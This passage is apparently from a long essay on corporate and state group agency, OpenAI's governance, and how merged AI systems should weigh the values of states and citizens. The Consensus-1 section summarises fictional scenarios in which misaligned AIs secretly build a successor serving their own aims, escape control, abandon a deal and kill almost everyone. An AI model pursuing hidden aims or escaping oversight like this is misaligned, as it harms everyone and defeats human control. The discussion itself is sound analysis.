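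It is less clear how well the arrangement works. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has 11 directors, and all but two also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website. The two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, called the non-profit's control "illusory" in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, although WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal, and the board reversed it within days.

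No court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued its leaders for breach of charitable trust and asked the court to undo the for-profit structure. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not reach the central questions in his complaint (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge agreed with the jury's finding and dismissed the case.

### A revised mission or a different company

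OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission. The Fletcher School reports that the company's tax filing for 2022 gave its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free from any need to generate a financial return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings year by year and found that the mission in the filing for 2024 is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety or freedom from financial pressure.

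The open letter had already quoted this shorter wording from the non-profit's articles of incorporation, so the tax filing may show only that OpenAI stopped adding to its legal purpose when describing it, not that its values changed. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, is a more substantial change. Euronews (2026) observed that AGI was central to the 2018 charter and is now one part of a wider programme of releasing AI. Yet OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep publishing the old charter and to have the company follow it, so a designer who had to idealise OpenAI's policies would now find two sets of them.

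If a company changes its purpose enough, we may doubt whether it is still the same company. One test is whether it made the change under its own rules. OpenAI has passed this test so far, and it would still pass after much further change, because the foundation's board may give up the special shares through which it controls the company. The board would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control. A test this easy to pass can't distinguish a company that has reconsidered its values from one whose new managers have discarded them.

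An organisation can remain the same organisation without keeping exactly the same purpose. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects in 1958, after a vaccine had brought polio under control. Most people would say that it was still the same charity, partly because the old purpose helps to explain the new one. An organisation that wanted to protect children from a crippling disease had a reason to take up another cause of childhood disability.

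This suggests that a better test for extrapolation is whether the body's earlier values, together with what it has learned, give it a reason for the change. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it expected to need substantial resources for its mission, and it has since learned how expensive AI is, which gives it a reason to take investment. This is a weaker reason for the non-profit to give up control, because the non-profit used its control to make sure that the money served the mission. The first plan would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants, as Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker. A charity that funds good causes with the proceeds of an AI company seems a different kind of body from one that decides how to build AGI. The final version kept the mission and the non-profit's power to appoint directors, so it is easier to see as a revision by the same body.

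The question has financial consequences, because a charity that hands its work to a different body should receive fair value for it. At the end of 2025, the foundation's holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the non-profit had nevertheless given up significant value in the restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. When a lawyer for Microsoft asked him whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue, Schizer answered that it could have had more money.

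## The United States: whether a group's wishes count for their own sake

Delaware's attorney general held OpenAI to its mission on behalf of the people the mission was meant to benefit. She did not have to assume that OpenAI itself would be worse off without it. But if a company or a nation has wishes that we can idealise, perhaps other people ought to respect those wishes for the sake of the company or nation itself.

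East Germany is a useful test because it ended by its own decision. In August 1990 its parliament voted to join West Germany, and on 3 October it ceased to exist. It had described itself as a socialist state for forty years. Suppose someone had extrapolated its socialist aims and found that East Germany, on reflection, would have wanted to survive. If its citizens, on reflection, wanted it to end, would the state's wish have been any reason to keep it going?

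### Normative individualism

List and Pettit's position implies that a group's wishes would not count for their own sake, even though they think states have attitudes of their own. They are normative individualists, who hold that only individual people, and perhaps individual animals, matter for their own sake, and that a group matters because of what it does for them. An oil company should answer for its spills, but its right to make contracts, like a state's right to make treaties, has to rest on the benefits to individuals. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015) applies the same reasoning to Citizens United, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court gave companies free-speech rights over political spending. On this view, companies should have such a right only if it serves individuals.

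A normative individualist can accept that a state has a volition that no citizen shares, and that we could work out what it is, but deny that this gives anyone an obligation to the state. The members-only view denies that the state has a volition at all.

Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, accepts that groups may be fit to hold legal rights but objects to List and Pettit's account of the value of granting them. List credits the main criticism to Briggs, among others, and describes it as a charge of inconsistency. List and Pettit's test of agency depends only on how a thing functions, so the critics ask why, if a company and a person both pass it, only the person's aims should count for their own sake.

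List concedes that the test gives no obvious answer. He suggests that the difference is consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the agent. He thinks groups can be aware of things, since the FBI can know a fact about a case and act on it. He also compares his university's holiday closure to sleep, because its offices shut, its email replies automatically, and it "wakes up" only for an emergency such as a scandal in the press. But none of this requires the university to feel anything. If feeling is what makes an agent matter for its own sake, and groups have no experiences, then List and Pettit can treat groups as agents without giving them the standing of people.

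### From rabbits to the United States

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has given the most developed argument that some groups have experiences. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), he starts from materialism, the view that people are conscious because the matter in them is organised in the right way. He argues that the United States may literally have a stream of experience, in addition to those of the people in it.

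He begins with two claims he expects most materialists to accept. Rabbits are conscious, because their brains are much like ours. And aliens who talked and behaved as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies were very different.

Schwitzgebel then imagines aliens whose parts do not touch. The brain of a "supersquid" is spread among a thousand limbs that communicate by flashes of light, so the limbs can detach and hunt across the sea while the animal remains a single mind. An "anthead" looks like a woolly mammoth but has ten million insects instead of neurons in its head and humps. It loves Shakespeare's plays, though none of the insects has any idea of Shakespeare. If these creatures described their dreams and took jobs in our companies, he thinks it would be mere prejudice to deny that they were conscious because of the gaps between their parts. And if a compact animal needs no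 more intelligence than a rabbit to be conscious, a scattered one should not need more.

The remaining question is whether the United States is as well organised as a rabbit. Schwitzgebel first estimates how much information passes between its roughly 300 million people. Each eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one part in 300 of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, the country has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections, roughly as many as a human brain has between its neurons.

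Schwitzgebel adds that the United States uses its information to pursue goals and keep track of itself, since a huge download would also move a lot of information. He doubts that a hamster does either better. The country's army goes around mountains, and its astronomers watch for dangerous asteroids. The Census Bureau counts the population, and the State Department announces the country's position on foreign affairs.

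Schwitzgebel is not sure whether his argument is a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or a reason to distrust general theories of the mind.

David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, the objection that the United States may do clever things mainly because the people in it are clever, and only slightly because of how they are connected. Suppose two small people sat in an anthead's hump and steered it by talking to each other. The anthead might discuss Shakespeare very well, but we would have little reason to think that it was conscious in addition to the two people. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mostly from one part of its brain, which passes the result to the rest. He adds that 300 million people exchange far more information than two do.

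The reply shows that a conscious animal can have capable parts. But the anthead example was persuasive because the anthead understood things that no insect in it could. When the State Department announces a position on Iran, the officials who wrote the announcement understand it. Schwitzgebel's case would be stronger if it relied on things the United States does that nobody in the country understands.

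### Integrated information

List's reply uses integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. According to the theory, a system is more conscious the higher its Φ (phi), which measures how far its parts depend on one another. List explains Φ with a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Φ can be calculated for a set of switches with rules that determine each switch's next position from the present positions. We divide the switches into two parts, A and B, leave A as it is, set B at random, and measure in bits how uncertain A's next state becomes. We then swap the roles of A and B, repeat the measurement, and add the two numbers. Φ is the total for the division at which the two parts depend on each other least, after an adjustment for the size of the smaller part.

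If four switches each reverse their own position, Φ is zero, because no switch affects another. If the four instead form a ring, where each copies the neighbour on its left, and the ring is divided into two adjacent pairs, one switch in each pair depends on the other pair. This gives one bit of uncertainty in each direction, so Φ is 2. Two offices with a thousand densely connected switches each, joined by one such link in each direction, also have a Φ of only 2. A system can process a great deal of information and still have a low Φ if it can be divided in two by cutting only a few connections.

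The theory has some support from neuroscience. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to produce no consciousness, and its neurons appear to be less integrated. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex of someone who is awake, activity spreads in a complex pattern, but when people lose consciousness, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

List gives three reasons for thinking that a company or a state would have a low Φ:

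- Its departments are largely self-contained.
- If a random process replaced part of its board or cabinet, the remaining members would carry on in a fairly orderly way.
- Individuals do most of the information processing in their own heads.

He concludes that Φ in a typical group agent is above zero but nowhere near that of a mouse.

The first and third reasons are plausible. The second is weaker, because Φ depends on how much the remaining directors' behaviour varies with what the others do, and orderly behaviour can vary a great deal. Directors who listened carefully to their random colleagues might make different but sensible decisions each time. List's estimate is also only an informed guess, because an exact calculation would require a complete wiring diagram of a state, which nobody has. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that a group could in principle be integrated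 enough to be conscious, though its experience would probably be very unlike its members'. List allows for this too, so the disagreement is mostly about groups that do not exist yet.

Tononi's theory also contains an "exclusion postulate": when one system is part of another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. People presumably have a higher Φ than their countries, so the postulate would rule out national consciousness. Schwitzgebel objects by imagining a country that votes on so many measures at once that its Φ almost equals that of a voter's brain. One more postal ballot could then make every voter unconscious, although they would all go on behaving as before. This seems a good reason to reject the exclusion postulate, but List's main argument does not depend on the postulate.

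Schwitzgebel is suspicious of any criterion that philosophers adopt mainly to deny that countries are conscious. François Kammerer offered one in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel replies that Kammerer's principle looks ad hoc, makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and may not even exclude all existing groups. Integrated information is less ad hoc, because Tononi proposed it to explain brains. But Aaronson has described a system that would have a very high Φ but only perform a dull calculation. List can accept this example because he only needs a high Φ to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. His argument makes it less likely that the United States is conscious, but only to the extent that we trust integrated information theory, which is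 disputed.

Even if the United States were conscious, it might not care about its own policies. It might feel nothing when it signed a treaty, but enjoy heavy traffic on its roads. Schwitzgebel advises anyone who believes it is conscious not to claim to know what enforcing an embargo feels like to it. An AI that correctly extrapolated the country's official aims would therefore still not know what was good for it. Schwitzgebel says he does not know whether conscious groups would have rights, and he worries about the moral implications.

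### How people describe companies' minds

Many people find the idea of a conscious country absurd, and some philosophers treat that reaction as evidence. Psychologists and philosophers have tested how common it is. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded. Participants readily accepted sentences about what the company intended or wanted, but much less readily accepted those about what it felt. They found it more natural to say that a company was upset about a court ruling than that it was "feeling upset". This fits List's distinction between agency and experience. However, the court ruling also gives the company a reason to be upset, and Adam Arico (2010) found that such context affects people's judgments. Schwitzgebel describes the research as more equivocal than he had expected.

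Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) compared people in the United States and Hong Kong. They concluded that the intuition that groups lack conscious experience depends partly on culture. Philosophers who reject group consciousness because it sounds absurd should therefore be less confident that it sounds absurd to everyone.

Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues (2014) studied beliefs and desires instead of feelings. In their first experiment, people were sometimes willing to attribute a mental state to a group but not to any of its members, as philosophers do with the committees on dress and telephones. In the second, people read about the mental states of individuals and groups, or predicted what they would do, while the researchers scanned their brains. The regions that people use to think about other minds, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal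 junction, were about equally active for groups and individuals.

These experiments help explain why people so naturally talk about what a country wants. But they scanned the brains of readers, and the results would have been the same whether or not the groups had minds. Likewise, people in Hong Kong and the United States may disagree about whether a company can feel pain, but their opinions don't determine whether it can.

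### Persons and national interests

Scholars of international relations also talk about what countries want, fear and believe. Many say this is only a convenient fiction, but Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, argues that it is more than that. Like List, he appeals to the success of theories that treat states as agents, which he thinks would be a miracle if the theories didn't refer to anything real. He adds that states know how to do things that no individual does. For instance, states fight modern wars even though nobody understands every task involved.

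Wendt sets three tests for a full person: having intentions, being an organism and being conscious. He thinks states clearly pass the first. On the second, he compares them to beehives. States maintain themselves and keep a boundary with the outside world, but they do not reproduce as animals do, and their citizens can outlive them. He therefore calls them superorganisms. On the third, he says states cannot be conscious if everything is ultimately physical. Schwitzgebel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise.

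Wendt recognises that this has political risks. It is easy to say that only citizens have rights if a state is nothing more than its citizens, but leaders may claim that people should make sacrifices for a state that is something more. He mentions fascism, genocide and war as possible results. He does not want to abandon the principle that individuals come first, but thinks it may need a better defence than the claim that states are not real. List's appeal to consciousness is one such defence, since it allows a state to be a real agent without giving it a claim on anyone's life.

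Critics doubt that states are persons even in Wendt's thinner sense. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) questions whether any state has ever been the perfectly unified agent he describes, and finds the idea itself suspect. Hone's *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory* accepts that the state is a real social structure but treats its personality as a metaphor.

A related objection is that the "national interest", the usual name for what a state is supposed to want, may just be a label for the policy that the government has chosen. If so, when a president says that a war is in the national interest, there is nothing for the president to be right or wrong about. Wendt's own article gives this objection some support. He notes that even information with an obvious bearing on a country's safety has no effect until someone presents it as a matter of national security.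 That person is usually an official, and another official might have presented something else.

This seems too strong as a general claim. If a minister says that a new dam will serve the national interest by protecting the capital from floods, and the dam makes the floods worse, she was wrong by the state's own standard. Officials also argue about the national interest, which would be odd if each could settle it by announcing a policy.

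The objection is much stronger when a state's aims conflict. Suppose the dam would protect the capital but submerge a valley that the country's founders regarded as sacred. If no law or settled policy ranks safety against heritage, more facts about the dam will not reveal which the state cares about more. The cabinet can choose, and its choice then becomes the state's policy, but the state had no earlier preference for the cabinet to discover. Extrapolating the national interest in such a case would also require making a choice. Neither choice would show that anyone should give the state what it wants for its own sake, rather than for the sake of the people whom the flood or the loss of the valley would affect.

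### What people can owe to organisations

We might still owe something to an organisation that feels nothing. In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener imagine Goldman Sachs complaining to an electoral commissioner that women and Black Americans won the vote long ago, but organisations still don't have it. The complaint is ridiculous, but people think they should keep their promises to organisations and can owe them gratitude. A satisfactory theory has to explain why we owe organisations these things but not a vote or a right to life.

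*Group Agents and Moral Status* bases its explanation on individuals' interest in taking part in successful collective action. It rejects explanations that appeal only to features of the organisation or only to features of its members. Suppose a town promises a volunteer lifeboat crew a piece of land for a new station, then sells it to a hotel. The volunteers all joined to rescue people together, and the town has made it harder for them to succeed at that, even though none of them was going to own the land and some may never have used the station.

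This view gives the crew's aims more weight than a count of its members' separate wishes would, because the volunteers have a stake in the crew achieving them. But that weight still depends on people. If all the volunteers lost interest and the town no longer needed a lifeboat, nobody would have to build the station merely because the crew's charter called for one. The view stays close to normative individualism, though it recognises interests that people have only as participants in a group.

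Someone who wants groups to count for their own sake could turn to Brandt's theory of a person's good, which is based on fully informed desires and does not mention experience. If we apply the theory directly to a state, the state has a good of its own whether or not it feels anything. But the same reasoning might also give much simpler things a good of their own. List points out that even a thermostat might count as an agent in a very basic sense, with a "belief" about the room's temperature and a "desire" for another temperature. Few people would worry about frustrating that desire. A defender could say that only more complex desires matter, but would then have to explain why complexity makes a difference in something that feels nothing.

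If East Germany had desires, they were certainly complex. In the election of March 1990, most of its voters backed parties that favoured unification. Many people still lost something when the state ended, including officials whose posts disappeared and workers whose factories later closed. Their losses were reasons to slow unification or compensate them, and a negotiator could have given those losses full weight without asking what the state itself would have wanted. It is hard to identify any further loss to the state that was not a loss to its people.

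## Merging two states' AI systems: whose values go in

When East Germany joined West Germany, voters from both could change the new government's policies at the next election. Two states' merged AI system may be harder to correct, especially if it is powerful and its aims are difficult to change. The drafters of a merger treaty would therefore have to decide in advance whose values go into the system and how much weight each state gets.

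### Building a joint successor

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs with two companies that could gain by cooperating. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the larger company has to keep making sure that its managers act in its interests. Dai argues that two AIs could merge without this continuing supervision. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and property. They would need to check only once, while building it, that the new AI had the agreed aims.

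Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Two AIs could verifiably adopt the same compromise utility function, or build a joint successor that had it. Dai thinks humans can't do this. Royal families did something slightly similar by marrying their heirs to each other, but they couldn't choose their grandchildren's values.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) objects that AIs may be no more able than people to merge utility functions, because they probably won't have explicit ones. It also compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by studying each other's brain scans. Whatever priorities a language model has lie somewhere in billions of numbers adjusted during training, so nobody can simply extract them and average them with another model's.

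A defender can reply that AIs could still negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it. That seems possible, but it loses much of the idea's appeal, because the two sides would have to infer the successor's aims from tests of its behaviour and might disagree about whether it had passed. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, goes further, arguing that a general AI should not have a utility function at all because ethicists have proved that several independent goals resist being combined into a single measure. Utility functions are still useful for describing the drafters' choice, as long as nobody assumes the machines already contain them.

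### Parties that disagree about the facts

Dai at first proposed averaging the two AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave two examples in which the AIs would refuse such a merger.

In the first case, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. Neither values a smaller share. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would get nothing and would not agree to merge. Both might accept a coin toss to choose the goal, but an AI that only maximises a weighted sum has no reason to toss a coin.

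In the second, the AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which could otherwise buy something worth 2 units of utility. The contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. On its own, each would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from an attempt and would go ahead. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying either, and try neither.

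Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what a jointly owned AI should do when its owners, who might be two nations, disagree about the facts and know that they disagree. He looks for Pareto optimal policies, which nobody can improve for one owner without making them worse for the other, when each owner judges by its own beliefs. He proves that every such policy has two features. The AI uses each owner's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that owner. And each owner's weight changes over time in proportion to how well its beliefs predicted what the AI has observed. If the owners start with weights *w*<sub>X</sub> and *w*<sub>Y</sub>, and gave an observation probabilities *P*<sub>X</sub> and *P*<sub>Y</sub>, the ratio of their weights afterwards is

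*w*<sub>X</sub>*P*<sub>X</sub> : *w*<sub>Y</sub>*P*<sub>Y</sub>

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Suppose they tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get by sharing. Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights can't do as well for both of them. With equal weights, it would always cut the cake in half.

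The instruction amounts to a bet, and states could make similar ones. Suppose X's intelligence service thinks there is a 40% chance that a third country will test a new weapon this year, and Y's puts the chance at 10%. If the two states start with equal weights and the test happens, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 in X's favour. If it doesn't happen, the ratio becomes 0.6 to 0.9, which gives Y 60% of the weight.

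In Critch's model, each owner has one set of beliefs and one set of values, which fits a person such as Alice better than a state. A treaty might combine the intelligence service's forecasts with the citizens' values, and if the forecasts were wrong, the citizens would lose influence because of the service's mistake.

The order of work also matters because of the bet, as it did for the three-member council. Critch shows that if the owners have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the AI maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi recommended. Extrapolation is supposed to correct factual errors, so parties who extrapolate first should agree about many more facts and have less to bet on. If they merge first, they keep their bets, and one party's weight falls when the facts become known. Extrapolating first seems better for a treaty about considered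 values, since a bad forecast doesn't make anyone's values less important. But confident negotiators may prefer to merge first, because each side expects to win the bet.

### Consensus-1

The mathematics takes the parties and their utility functions as given. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the two governments are wrong about who the parties are.

In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China have armed themselves with AI-designed weapons by 2029. To end the arms race, they accept their AIs' proposal to replace both systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries, and everyone else, flourish. The two AIs design the successor together, and both countries install it on their chips in place of the old systems, with international monitoring. But neither of the old AIs had the aims its country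 intended. Consensus-1 is built to pursue a compromise between their actual aims, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the other ending, American developers notice in time that their AI has the wrong aims. A committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials must then approve changes to the document that sets out the AI's goals. This solves the problem of the wrong aims, but it leaves a small group to decide the aims of a very powerful system.

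In a sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Consensus-1 publicly enforces an arms-control treaty and secretly enforces a deal between three AIs over the rest of the universe. A Chinese AI gets half of space, an escaped American AI gets a quarter, and an AI that really serves the United States and its allies gets the last quarter. Senior American officials know about the deal, but the Chinese government doesn't, and its own AI eventually abandons it. The author first tried an ending in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but dropped it after running into problems, and was not sure whether this reflected a lack of imagination or something about the world.

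Both stories are fictional, so they are not evidence that anything like this will happen, but they show a gap in Dai's proposal. Consensus-1 would pass the check Dai describes, because it has the aims its designers agreed on. The governments needed a different check, one that showed whether those designers were representing them.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes into account everyone it affects. They are willing to describe governments and businesses as having goals when this is useful, so a government can be an operator. Even if Consensus-1 perfectly carried out the wishes of both governments, and so was directly aligned with both, it might still do something that neither country's people would want.

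### Three policies

Suppose X has 10 million citizens and Y has 30 million. Their merged AI will control a large new supply of energy and materials. It can build an armed reserve against other countries, spend the resources on joint development in X and Y, or leave them for later generations. The table gives each policy's value to each government as it is today, and its average value to each country's citizens after extrapolation.

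| | Armed reserve | Joint development | Leaving resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of X | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Government of Y | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Citizens of X | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Citizens of Y | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The AI multiplies each party's figures by its weight, adds them up and picks the policy with the highest total.

| Parties | Weights (X to Y) | Armed reserve | Joint development | Leaving resources |
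|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 1 to 1 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Governments | 1 to 3 | **0.925** | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Citizens | 1 to 1 | 0.25 | **0.80** | 0.75 |
| Citizens | 1 to 3 | 0.275 | 0.75 | **0.875** |

If the parties are the governments, the AI builds an armed reserve, which both countries' citizens like least. Both governments like it best, so the AI chooses it whatever the weights. If the parties are the citizens, the policy depends on the weights. Counting the two countries equally leads to joint development, and counting every person equally leads the AI to leave the resources alone. The AI switches from joint development to leaving the resources alone when Y's share of the weight passes four-sevenths, or about 57%.

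That is close enough to an even split for Critch's bets to matter. Suppose the treaty starts the two citizenries at equal weights, then adjusts the weights by how accurately each forecast the weapons test. Assume also that the outcome doesn't change what the citizens of either country think of the three policies. If the test happens, X's weight rises to 80% and the AI chooses joint development. If it doesn't, Y's weight rises to 60% and the AI leaves the resources for later generations.

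Even equal weights are not fully neutral, because their effect depends on how each country's preferences are scaled. As with the simulated countries, doubling all the figures for Y's citizens would not change their own choices. But it would make the AI leave the resources alone, because it has the same effect as doubling Y's weight. The drafters could require that each party's best option count as 1 and its worst as 0. That rule makes no difference here, since the gap between best and worst is 0.7 in both countries, but in general it would treat a people with mild preferences as if they cared as much as a people whose survival was at stake.

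The governments may also refuse to sign. Critch points out that Pareto optimality alone is too weak a standard, because a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other meets it. He also notes that each side will compare any offer with what it could get without a deal. Suppose each government expects 0.7 from keeping its own AI. Joint development is worth only 0.6 to either of them, so both would reject the merger, even if their citizens would be much better off with it. The citizens don't have the same alternative, because they have no AI of their own to keep.

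### Whose reflection counts

In the example, citizens may want something different from their governments because they are different people from the officials, or because they have reflected and the officials haven't. A cabinet that learned more might also lose interest in the armed reserve, for instance if it found it had exaggerated the threat from other countries. So before choosing the citizens over the government, the drafters should ask what each would want after reflection.

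Officials have the authority to sign treaties, and they know secrets that bear on whether an armed reserve is necessary. That is some reason to rely on them, but they can share what they know with whoever does the reflecting, just as the council could have learned about floods from the engineer's report. If the remaining disagreement is about values, it is hard to see why a defence minister's should count for more than a nurse's. A minister whose department would grow because of the armed reserve also has a personal reason to want it.

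Counting the citizens requires further choices, because an average can hide a minority. X's citizens value joint development at 0.9 on average. This could mean that every citizen values it at 0.9, or that nine-tenths value it at 1 and the other tenth, whose farms would make way for the new factories, value it at 0. The AI would treat both cases identically. A treaty could instead rule out any policy that a sizeable group finds intolerable, but the drafters would then have to define a sizeable group, and a group that wanted to block a policy would have a reason to exaggerate.

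Residents who can't vote could also change the result. Suppose 18 million of Y's 30 million people are foreign workers, who share the values of the 12 million citizens. (In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners are an even larger share of the population.) If the treaty counts all residents, Y has three-quarters of the weight and the AI leaves the resources alone. If it counts only citizens, Y's share falls to about 55%, and joint development wins by 0.79 to 0.77. The workers also live under the merged system, so it seems wrong to leave them out. But if residence is enough, a government can gain weight by admitting more people before the count, as it could under a national version of Yudkowsky's proposal.

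The third policy is meant to help later generations, who can't take part. There is also no fixed list of them, because who is born will depend partly on which policy the AI chooses. The drafters could appoint someone to represent them, but Y's citizens presumably assign a value of 1.0 to leaving resources because they already care about their descendants. Adding the descendants as a party would therefore count the same interests twice. The drafters could avoid this by removing that concern from the citizens' figures, but the figures would then no longer show what the citizens want on reflection. It may be better to treat the interests of later generations as a limit on what the present parties may do, for example by forbidding them to use up everything.

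### The state as an extra party

A negotiator might propose a compromise that includes both the governments and the citizens as parties. The two governments would split half of the weight equally, and the two citizenries would split the other half by population. The armed reserve would then score about 0.61, joint development 0.68 and leaving the resources 0.49. The AI would choose joint development, although the citizens alone, weighted by population, would have left the resources for later.

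The purpose of giving governments half the weight is unclear. If a state's aims repeat its citizens' values, including the state counts the citizens twice. The double counting also favours the smaller country. Under the same division, X would have 37.5% of the total weight for its 10 million people and Y 62.5% for its 30 million, so each citizen of X would count 1.8 times as much as each citizen of Y.

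If a state's aims differ from its citizens' values, as in the example, the extra weight goes to something the citizens on the whole don't want even after reflection. A normative individualist would see no reason to give it weight, except where it reflects somebody's interests that the citizens' figures leave out. Someone who thinks a state counts for its own sake could defend the extra weight, but would have to say how much a state's wishes count compared with a person's, which the theory of group agency doesn't specify.

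Counting both also has a more modest justification. The United States gives every state two senators, whatever its size, and divides House seats by population. One can defend this as protection for people in small states, whom the others could otherwise always outvote, without supposing that Delaware itself has wishes. X might reasonably refuse to merge without similar protection. In that case the drafters should give extra weight to X's citizens rather than its government, because the government's figures would move the AI towards the armed reserve, the option X's citizens like least.

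### Letting each state decide

The procedural view would let the drafters avoid choosing between officials and citizens. Each state would decide under its own constitution what to put into the merged AI, with better information and more time than usual. X's parliament might study the question for a year, and Y might hold a referendum after a series of deliberative polls. The states would have to ratify the treaty in some such way anyway, and people who dislike the outcome would at least have had as much chance to influence it as they have with other laws.

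But the two procedures may produce different kinds of answer, and the AI's policy could then depend on which country held a referendum. Suppose X's parliament adopts its government's figures and Y's referendum produces its citizens' figures. With equal weights, the armed reserve and joint development tie at 0.65. If instead X held the referendum and Y left the matter to its government, joint development would win by 0.75 to 0.55.

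A state can also gain by choosing a representative who doesn't share its people's values. Suppose the treaty gives X 40% of the weight and Y 60%. If both send their citizens' figures, leaving the resources alone narrowly beats joint development, 0.80 to 0.78. If X sends its government's figures instead, joint development wins with 0.66, ahead of leaving the resources alone at 0.60 and the armed reserve at 0.58. X's citizens prefer this result, since they value joint development at 0.9 and leaving the resources alone at only 0.5. They get it because their government, which wants weapons, is so strongly against leaving the resources alone. This resembles the strategic voting Moen described in small groups, except that here a whole country misstates its values. Once both sides understand the tactic, neither can trust the other's figures.

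Merging is also difficult if the states want to keep giving the AI instructions afterward. In the 2019 post, Dai notes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seems unable to merge with one that doesn't, or that allows it in a different way. States face the same problem, because if X's parliament can rewrite the shared AI's aims whenever it likes, Y has gained very little from the treaty. The states could require both to agree to any change, but then the AI would keep its old aims whenever they disagreed, even when one people had changed its mind for good reasons.

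### Proposals for joint projects

Recent proposals for joint AI projects mostly leave the choice of values to governments. One of the most detailed is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that includes a draft treaty. It proposes that several countries build AGI together instead of merging their existing systems, but they would still have to agree on its aims. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them so that people can criticise something concrete.

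Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would not get votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Setting limits on the AI's written goals would count as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty's example of such a limit is a ban on the AI being loyal to any one country or person.

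The second requirement for major decisions, the founders' agreement, may matter more than it seems to. If companies bought all of the 23% and only the other shares carried votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or about 67.5%. That is more than two-thirds, so only the second requirement would prevent it from making major decisions without any other country. The draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

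A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why countries should have fixed, weighted votes. With one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could take control by increasing its population, which might become very easy if digital people counted. Fixed weights prevent this, but the note concedes they could become badly out of proportion as populations change. It also expects the project's board to have the final say whenever the AI's written goals are unclear or need changing.

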